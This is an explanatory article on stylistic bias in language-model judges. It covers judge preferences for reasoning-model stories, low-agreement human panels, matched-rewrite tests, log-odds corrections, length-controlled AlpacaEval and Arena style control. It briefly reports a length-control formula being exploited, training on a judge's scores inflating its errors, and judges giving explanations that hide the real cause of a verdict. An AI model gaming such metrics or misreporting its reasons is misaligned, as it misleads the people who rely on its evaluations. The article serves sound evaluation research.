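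The benchmark uses the scores to compare 11 models, whose averages run from 2.68 to 3.88, with most neighbouring models less than 0.1 points apart. Averaging many scores reduces random errors, so the ranking could still be accurate, but it wouldn't reduce a consistent preference for one model's style. An extra 0.1 points for that style could reverse the order of two neighbouring models while hardly changing the average gap.

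### Stories from reasoning models

A judge that agreed with people on one set of texts can fail on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used an ensemble of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 to score short stories for empathy, engagement and three other qualities. The ensemble's scores correlated with people's at 0.644 on 97 older stories, but this figure is probably optimistic because the researchers had used the same stories to choose the best judge for each quality.

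The judge was then tested on 60 new pairs of stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length, and the other from a model without that training. The judge scored the stories separately, and the one with the higher average score won. Seven students of English and psychology also chose the story they preferred.

| | GPT-5 against GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 |
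|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 20 |
| Human votes for the reasoning model | 61.4% | 42.9% |
| Judge's choices of the reasoning model | 100% | 95% |
| Average words per sentence | 12.4 against 18.9 | 10.6 against 10.7 |
| Perplexity | 16.3 against 9.5 | 8.9 against 5.1 |

Overall, the judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while human readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts pairs and the other counts votes. If 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that perfectly predicted the majority would choose that story every time.

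The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence of a real difference between the judge and the readers, because the readers tended to prefer V3's stories while the judge consistently preferred R1's. The judge agreed with the readers' choice, apparently meaning the majority's, on only 30% of these pairs. Its preference was not large, averaging 0.21 points on the five-point scale.

Sentence length may explain part of the judge's preference. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences (the correlation between sentence length and engagement score was −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were much shorter than GPT-4o's. Readers also tended to prefer the story with the shorter sentences, so some of the judge's preference may be justified. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length, and the judge still chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. Story length doesn't explain that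 result either, because R1's stories were longer and longer stories generally got lower scores on most of the qualities.

Another possible explanation is that judges favour text that seems familiar. To test this, the researchers measured each story's perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens each time. A judge that preferred familiar text should choose the story with the lower perplexity. According to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the ensemble, the reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs.

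This is good evidence that familiarity didn't cause the preference, at least for Llama 3.1. Two of the three judge models also predate most reasoning models, so they are unlikely to have acquired a preference for such stories from their training data. The researchers didn't measure perplexity with Qwen3.5, which is newer. Perplexity also measures only how predictable the words are, so a story with unusual wording could still have a very familiar plot. And a judge could slightly favor familiar text but have a stronger preference that outweighs this.

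The study concerns stories, and readers can reasonably differ over whether a story is moving. A step in an argument either follows or doesn't, so a judge's preference for short sentences in fiction isn't evidence that it would accept a bad argument written in short sentences.

### What can readers who disagree establish?

People also disagree about arguments. For *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues asked ten graduate students from a communication faculty to assess causal chains written by OpenAI's o1. One chain led from climate change to ocean acidification, the death of shell-forming organisms, damage to marine food webs, the collapse of fish populations and, finally, species at risk of extinction. Four students judged whether each of the 36 chains was coherent, meaning that every step followed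 naturally from the one before, and whether all its links were causal.

Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.035 for coherence and 0.084 for the causal links. A majority still found 24 of the 36 chains coherent, and Allein and colleagues conclude that the human evaluation confirmed the chains' coherence.

The majority votes don't identify which chains were coherent. If each student called a chain coherent 71% of the time, regardless of the chain, at least three of the four would agree that a chain was coherent in about two thirds of cases, which is what happened. The votes show that these students accepted most of what they read, but four different students might well have rejected a different third of the chains.

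Model judges disagreed with the students' majority verdict on the causal links in half of the 36 chains. The researchers had chosen 18 chains that the models mostly judged sound and 18 that they mostly didn't, while the student majority accepted 27. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with these totals would also disagree on about half. But the students agreed so little with one another that even an excellent judge would have struggled to match them.

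The models and the students may also have applied different standards. A chain failed the models' test if any link also seemed to work in reverse, as links often do in climate systems with feedback loops. Most of the models rejected the ocean acidification chain, although all four students accepted it.

Readers who disagree about individual texts can still provide a human baseline for stylistic bias, because the baseline is a rate that researchers can estimate by asking enough people about enough texts. If half of all readers prefer headings and half don't, the rate is 50% even though agreement on any one text is no better than chance. The 30-pair check on markdown was therefore informative although its two readers barely agreed. The ratings of R1's chains also compared averages, so they didn't need every reader to agree about every chain. But one person's rating can't show that a judge misjudged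 a particular text if the next person would have rated it differently.

When raters agree little with each other, it is also easy to overstate how well a judge performs. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three studies of judges for software, including one in which nine students rated the readability of code with an α of only 0.23. Such studies often compare a judge with the panel's median rating but compare people with each other. He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others. On this fairer test, the best judge from each study did worse than people overall, and using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

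Some model judges had seemed to outperform human raters on the most disputed texts. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place in one dataset, that person also seemed to outperform the others. Choosing texts because certain raters disagree on them guarantees low agreement among those raters, so an outside rater looks better by comparison.

High agreement among a panel's raters doesn't make the panel the right standard for a model judge. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence. Scores from an older judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' average ratings and 0.03 with the crowd workers'. The two averages had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, respectively, so random variation can't explain the difference. The experts' average predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge's scores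 did.

The experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which may have increased their agreement. The crowd workers agreed without seeing one another's scores, but their ratings depended on the news article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it. Those ratings would therefore be little use for comparing summarisation systems, even though they would pass a standard reliability check.

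## How to test a judge for stylistic bias and correct its scores

A developer can test a judge with matched rewrites and a panel of ordinary readers, who can provide a baseline for style even if they often disagree. For example, the developer of a judge that grades worked solutions in mathematics might want to know whether headings affect its scores.

### Running the test

The first step is to define the criterion the judge should grade, because this determines what counts as bias. Headings, for example, may deserve some credit for readability but none for validity. The developer should define the criterion before seeing any scores, since almost any result is easy to justify afterwards.

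Each matched rewrite should change only one feature, so the version with headings shouldn't also be longer or more confident. A program can insert or remove headings without changing the sentences, which is safer than asking a language model for a new version. Changing other features, such as tone, requires new sentences, so a paraphrase in the original style is a useful control. It also helps to add the feature to some texts and remove it from others, so that any slight damage from rewriting lowers each style's scores about equally.

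Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should check that both versions contain the same steps, numbers and claims. They should also check that the style changed as planned, which didn't always happen in Soumik's length test. Faulty pairs should be removed before the judge sees them, so that its verdicts can't influence which pairs are kept.

A judge that gives every text the same score will pass a test of style alone. The developer therefore needs versions with worse reasoning, for example with 45 minutes converted to 0.45 hours, in both styles. Suppose the average validity scores out of 5 are:

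| | Plain | With headings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Solutions with one false step | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Headings add 0.1 points to the scores of correct solutions and 0.9 to those of wrong ones, so they cut the penalty for a false step from 2.2 points to 1.4. A test that used only correct solutions would have missed most of this bias, partly because those solutions already score near 5 and have little room to rise.

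A pairwise judge should grade every pair in both orders, and some pairs twice in the same order to measure how often its verdict changes by chance. Human readers then get the same pairs, the same question and the same options, including a tie if the judge can choose one. Readers who grade readability should be the people the text is for, and those who grade validity must be able to check the mathematics.

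The result should include the direction of the effect, the share of ties and a margin of error. If the judge and the readers each make one choice per pair, the margin on the difference between their rates is roughly 7 percentage points with 400 pairs and about 14 with 100. Adding pairs narrows the margin much more than collecting more verdicts on the same pairs. Separate results for each subject are also useful, since the effect can vary widely between subjects, as it did in Soumik's test of markdown.

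### Subtracting the effect of headings

The developer can also use the test to correct the judge's results. Suppose model A always uses headings, model B never does, and the judge prefers A's answer in 65% of comparisons. In matched rewrites, the judge prefers the version with headings 60% of the time. Neither set of comparisons has ties.

Taking 10 points off A's win rate would be simple, but it makes no sense for a model that wins only 5% of the time. The usual solution is to subtract log-odds instead:

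L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is a win rate. L(0.65) is 0.62 and L(0.60) is 0.41, which leaves 0.21. Converted back, that is a win rate of about 55%. Simple subtraction happens to give the same figure here, but for a model that wins 95% of comparisons the log-odds method gives 93%, not 85%.

This removes the whole effect of headings, which is right if the criterion is validity. If it is readability and human readers prefer the version with headings 55% of the time, only the judge's excess preference should go. L(0.55) is 0.20, so the calculation becomes

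0.62 − (0.41 − 0.20) = 0.41

and A's adjusted win rate is about 60%. The choice of criterion therefore makes a difference of five points, half as much as the full correction.

Corrections also add uncertainty. If A's win rate and the rate for the rewrites each come from 200 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for A's original 65% runs from about 58% to 72%. The interval for the adjusted 55% runs from about 45% to 65%, so it is no longer clear that A is better.

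The calculation assumes that headings add the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison, however much better one answer is. That could easily be false, because a judge might rely on headings only when it can't tell which answer is better. This would happen in every matched pair, because the content is the same, but perhaps in only 20% of real comparisons. Headings would then have added 0.2 × (60% − 50%), or 2 points, to A's win rate, and the right correction would lower it to 63%, not 55%.

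The average effect of a stylistic feature can also be wrong for particular texts. If headings raise the scores of long proofs and lower those of two-line answers, subtracting the average effect will undercorrect the proofs' scores and move the short answers' scores in the wrong direction.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Writing matched rewrites for every model on a leaderboard would be a lot of work. An alternative is to estimate the effect of style from comparisons that already exist. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a baseline model. They wanted to know how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression is

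log-odds of winning = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The terms are:

- **θ_m − θ_b:** the difference in general strength between model m and baseline b.
- **ΔL:** the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. The standard deviation of this difference is s.
- **φ:** how much a difference in length changes the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less.
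- **γ_x:** the difficulty of instruction x. The ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win rates over all the instructions. Models with short answers mostly rose:

| Model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
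| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 33.2% | 29.7% | Down 8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 3.5% | 3.0% | Down 12 |

The adjustment also made the benchmark harder to manipulate with a prompt. Without length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. With length control, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers still did worse than the standard ones, which may be fair if they left something out.

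Dubois and colleagues compared the new ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, as evidence that the new ranking was better. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also tend to favour longer answers, so a judge that matches their ranking may still have a length bias. But the higher correlation suggests that the judge had favoured length more than people do.

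Someone who knows the length-control formula can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was rightly low, at 3.7%. But the regression attributed the losses to length, and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. Training a model on a judge's scores can also magnify the judge's errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where the training judge's scores rose while a stronger judge's scores fell.

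### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 the group that ran Chatbot Arena applied a similar method to its human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the model as

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

where β is a model's strength, z holds the differences in style between the two answers, γ holds the effect of each difference, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. For length, z is a rescaled version of

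(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

so a gap of 20 tokens matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for the three kinds of formatting ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. An increase of one unit in the rescaled length measure would raise a 50% chance to 56%, and the same increase in any formatting measure would raise it to 51% at most. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. A feature's coefficient can therefore include the effects of features that the regression omits.

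With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style explained part of GPT-4o-mini's high original position, which had surprised people.

This method would fail if the data covered only models A and B from the worked example. A always uses headings and B never does, so the regression couldn't separate the effect of headings from voters' preference for A. An estimate is possible on Arena because many of its models use headings in some answers and not in others. But this requires assuming that headings have the same effect whichever model uses them.

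Correcting for length is harder when the extra length makes an answer better. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues distinguish the amount of information in an answer, which depends on its length, from qualities that don't, such as correctness. They found that length affects a judge's preference through the amount of information. If so, adjusting for length removes some of the credit for content. This matters a great deal for chains of reasoning, where the extra length may consist of steps that a shorter answer leaves out.

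### What leaderboards do now

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view of the text leaderboard on 28 October 2026. The operators have also developed a version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, that controls for tone by adding the number of emojis and a five-level measure of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard with its own style control.

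According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to showing ratings without the style correction by default in August 2025, because style had different effects on search answers. A developer who grades legal analyses or proofs should therefore be wary of using a coefficient estimated from general chat.

The method also works for influences other than style. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ongoing conversations and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each of these biases to the regression.

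These leaderboards adjust human votes, so they remove stylistic preferences that readers really have. The result estimates which model people would choose if the answers had the same style. That can be useful, but it differs from correcting a judge towards human opinion, which should remove only the part of the judge's stylistic preference that exceeds that of human readers.

### A current judge at equal length

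Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of adjustment for a judge of reasoning in *Reasoning Consensus*. Their system breaks twelve chains of thought about a question into steps and merges equivalent steps into a graph. It then extracts the explanation whose steps have the most support across the chains. Claude Opus 5.5, the judge, compared each of these consensus explanations with a randomly chosen explanation of the same answer from the same graph. It considered grounding, soundness and gaps on 1,619 questions, and saw each pair in both orders.

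The regression is

log-odds that the consensus wins = β₀ + β_L × log₂(ℓ_c / ℓ_a) + β_o × o + u_q

where ℓ_c and ℓ_a are the lengths of the consensus and alternative explanations, o is +1 or −1 depending on which came first, and u_q allows for differences between questions. At equal length the logarithm is zero, so the length term disappears.

The judge chose the consensus explanation 57% of the time. At equal length, the estimate is 61%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 64%. The adjustment raised the figure because the consensus explanations were shorter on average and the judge favored longer ones. The length coefficient was 1.19, so doubling an explanation's relative length multiplied its odds of winning by about 3.3. If two explanations would each win half the time at equal length, making one twice as long as the other would raise its win rate to about 77%.

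The correction didn't always favour the consensus. On graduate-level science questions, the judge's preference fell from 61% to 56% (interval 47% to 63%), so the judge may have had no preference.

The first explanation won 50.8% of the time, so order had almost no average effect. Still, the verdict changed in 15% of pairs when the order was reversed. Some of those changes may be random, but an average near 50% doesn't mean that a single verdict would be the same in the other order.

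The coefficient of 1.19 isn't a pure measure of bias, because the judge's task included looking for gaps and a longer explanation may have fewer of them. Parulekar and colleagues didn't vary length while holding the steps fixed, and no human readers judged the same pairs. The 61% is good evidence that length alone didn't create the preference for the consensus, but the true size of that preference is less certain.

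### Rewriting every text in one style

A developer can convert all the texts to one style before the judge sees them, instead of adjusting the scores. This can remove differences in tone, layout and wording. It suits tests of validity, where the judge may need only a plain list of steps.

Rewriting a solution before grading defeats the purpose of a readability score, because the judge would be grading the rewriter's prose. It can also distort coherence scores. The rewriter would put the numbers in the disordered train solution in the right order, and the judge would give credit for a connection that the original lacked. A rewriter might also correct 0.45 hours to 0.75 or supply a missing step. Rewriting solutions with known errors and counting how many errors remain would show how often this happens.

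Parulekar and colleagues used a similar process, in which a model turned the chains of thought into numbered lists of steps before the judge saw them. Students compared 30 extracted steps with the source passages and made three judgments of each. The source fully supported the step in 64% of judgments, partly supported it in 32%, and didn't support it in 3%. If a rewriter changes the meaning of even a few steps, those changes could matter more than the stylistic bias it removes. The judge also still had a strong preference for length despite the common format, since the 1.19 comes from these lists.

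Ji and colleagues' trained style detector and Roytburg and colleagues' transfer utility avoid rewriting, but they have the weaknesses already described.

### Changing how the judge scores

Scoring each criterion in a separate request can reduce spillover but doesn't always remove it, as Wu and Aji found with GPT-4. The same prose appears in every request, so its style can still influence each score. Separate requests also cost more and leave the developer to decide how much each criterion should count.

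Using several judges averages out individual models' quirks. It can't remove a preference they all share, and a majority vote may strengthen it. A panel can also outvote the one judge that detected an error. The strategies Soumik tried left most of the preference for markdown in place.

To calibrate a judge on human labels, a developer collects human scores for a sample of texts, then fits a formula that predicts those scores from the judge's. This can correct a judge that is too generous overall, but it can't remove stylistic bias unless the formula also takes a measure of style as an input. If the judge's score is the only input, a tidy wrong solution and a terse correct one that both get a 4 will also get the same corrected score.

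A corrected judge will still reproduce the preferences of the human graders who supplied the labels. If they gave tidy solutions extra marks for validity, the judge will too, so the labels should come from people who checked the reasoning. The developer will also need new labels after switching to another judge model, because different models have different biases.

### Structured grading in mathematics

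In mathematics, a developer can give the judge a more specific task than forming an impression. *Rethinking LLM Judges* compares grading methods on two sets of competition solutions with human grades. Letting the judge reason freely before scoring often made its grades less consistent and had little effect on their agreement with human grades, while giving the reasoning a fixed structure often improved agreement. Multi-step methods, including debates between models, did worse than simpler ones. The most reliable method was a single prompt that told the judge to compare the solution with a reference answer. It was among the three best methods for all five models and the best for three of them.

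A judge that looks for steps matching the reference may mark down a correct proof that takes a different route. Fixed grading steps can also lower the score of an unusual but valid argument.

The wording of a rubric also matters. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Small problems in the rubrics' wording often misled the judges and were a major cause of disagreement with human grades. When the three scores were within one point of each other, the researchers used the lowest, because in their experience judges are too generous.

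A developer needs to know whether a judge is too strict or too lenient before choosing a correction, because taking the lowest of several scores would be wrong for a strict judge. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found that their models sometimes deducted too many points from undergraduate exam answers and missed valid partial reasoning. Taking the lowest score would probably have made these marks worse. Telling the models to award partial credit generously brought the marks closer to human ones for every model family. The researchers wrote this instruction after seeing the models' first attempts, so it might help less on another exam.

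None of these three studies isolates the effect of style. A judge could agree better with human graders because it catches more errors, awards partial credit more sensibly or ignores the prose, and only matched rewrites would show how much ignoring the prose contributed.

*Beyond Benchmarks* also checked every solution by hand, which is the safest remedy but gives up much of the saving from using a judge. To work faster, the reviewers could read the jury's explanations. This carries some risk because an explanation can be persuasive without being the real reason for the score.

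### Why the judge's reasons aren't proof

A judge may choose a padded text and write that it is more detailed, or choose a confident one and write that it is more precise. Style may have caused the verdict even though the explanation doesn't mention it. When a judge writes its verdict first, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small open models as judges. In most of the experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have won. The researchers then padded one of them with redundant text or made its tone more confident, and compared three prompts:

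- **Direct:** the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- **Criteria:** the prompt also tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence first:** the judge writes notes with quotations for each criterion, then scores the summaries using only those notes.

The table gives the range across the five judges. The shift is the increase in the share of verdicts in favor of the altered summary. An explanation "echoes" the change if its wording resembles a description of the change.

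| | Direct | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: shift in verdicts | 4 to 11 points | 9 to 14 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Padding: explanations that echo it | 30% to 55% | 48% to 70% | 15% to 26% |
| Confident tone: shift in verdicts | 4 to 11 points | 8 to 14 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Confident tone: explanations that echo it | 48% to 67% | 50% to 70% | 18% to 26% |

Listing the criteria made the judges easier to sway, even with padding, which should have counted against a summary because conciseness was one of the criteria. So a judge may not have applied sensible criteria even if its explanation is organised around them. The result doesn't show that structured reasoning is harmful, because the judges may have seen the criteria without reasoning through them. The paper describes notes on each criterion before the verdict, but the printed prompt puts the verdict before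 the explanation.

Tapwal and colleagues also gave the summaries false labels for the kind of system that wrote them. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are hard to take literally, because unrelated texts would score 0.5 by the paper's formula, so the new explanations would have to be nearly the opposite of the old ones. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the numbers may be that share instead. Either way, the explanations depended on a label that had no bearing on the quality of the summaries.

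The prompt that asks judges to write the evidence first looks promising, but part of its advantage comes from ties. Without labels or added style, judges using this prompt called a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons, while judges using the direct prompt almost never did. A tie is the right answer when two summaries have the same content, but these tests can't show whether the judges would also call a tie when one summary is better. The study also has no confidence intervals, repeated runs or human check of the explanations.
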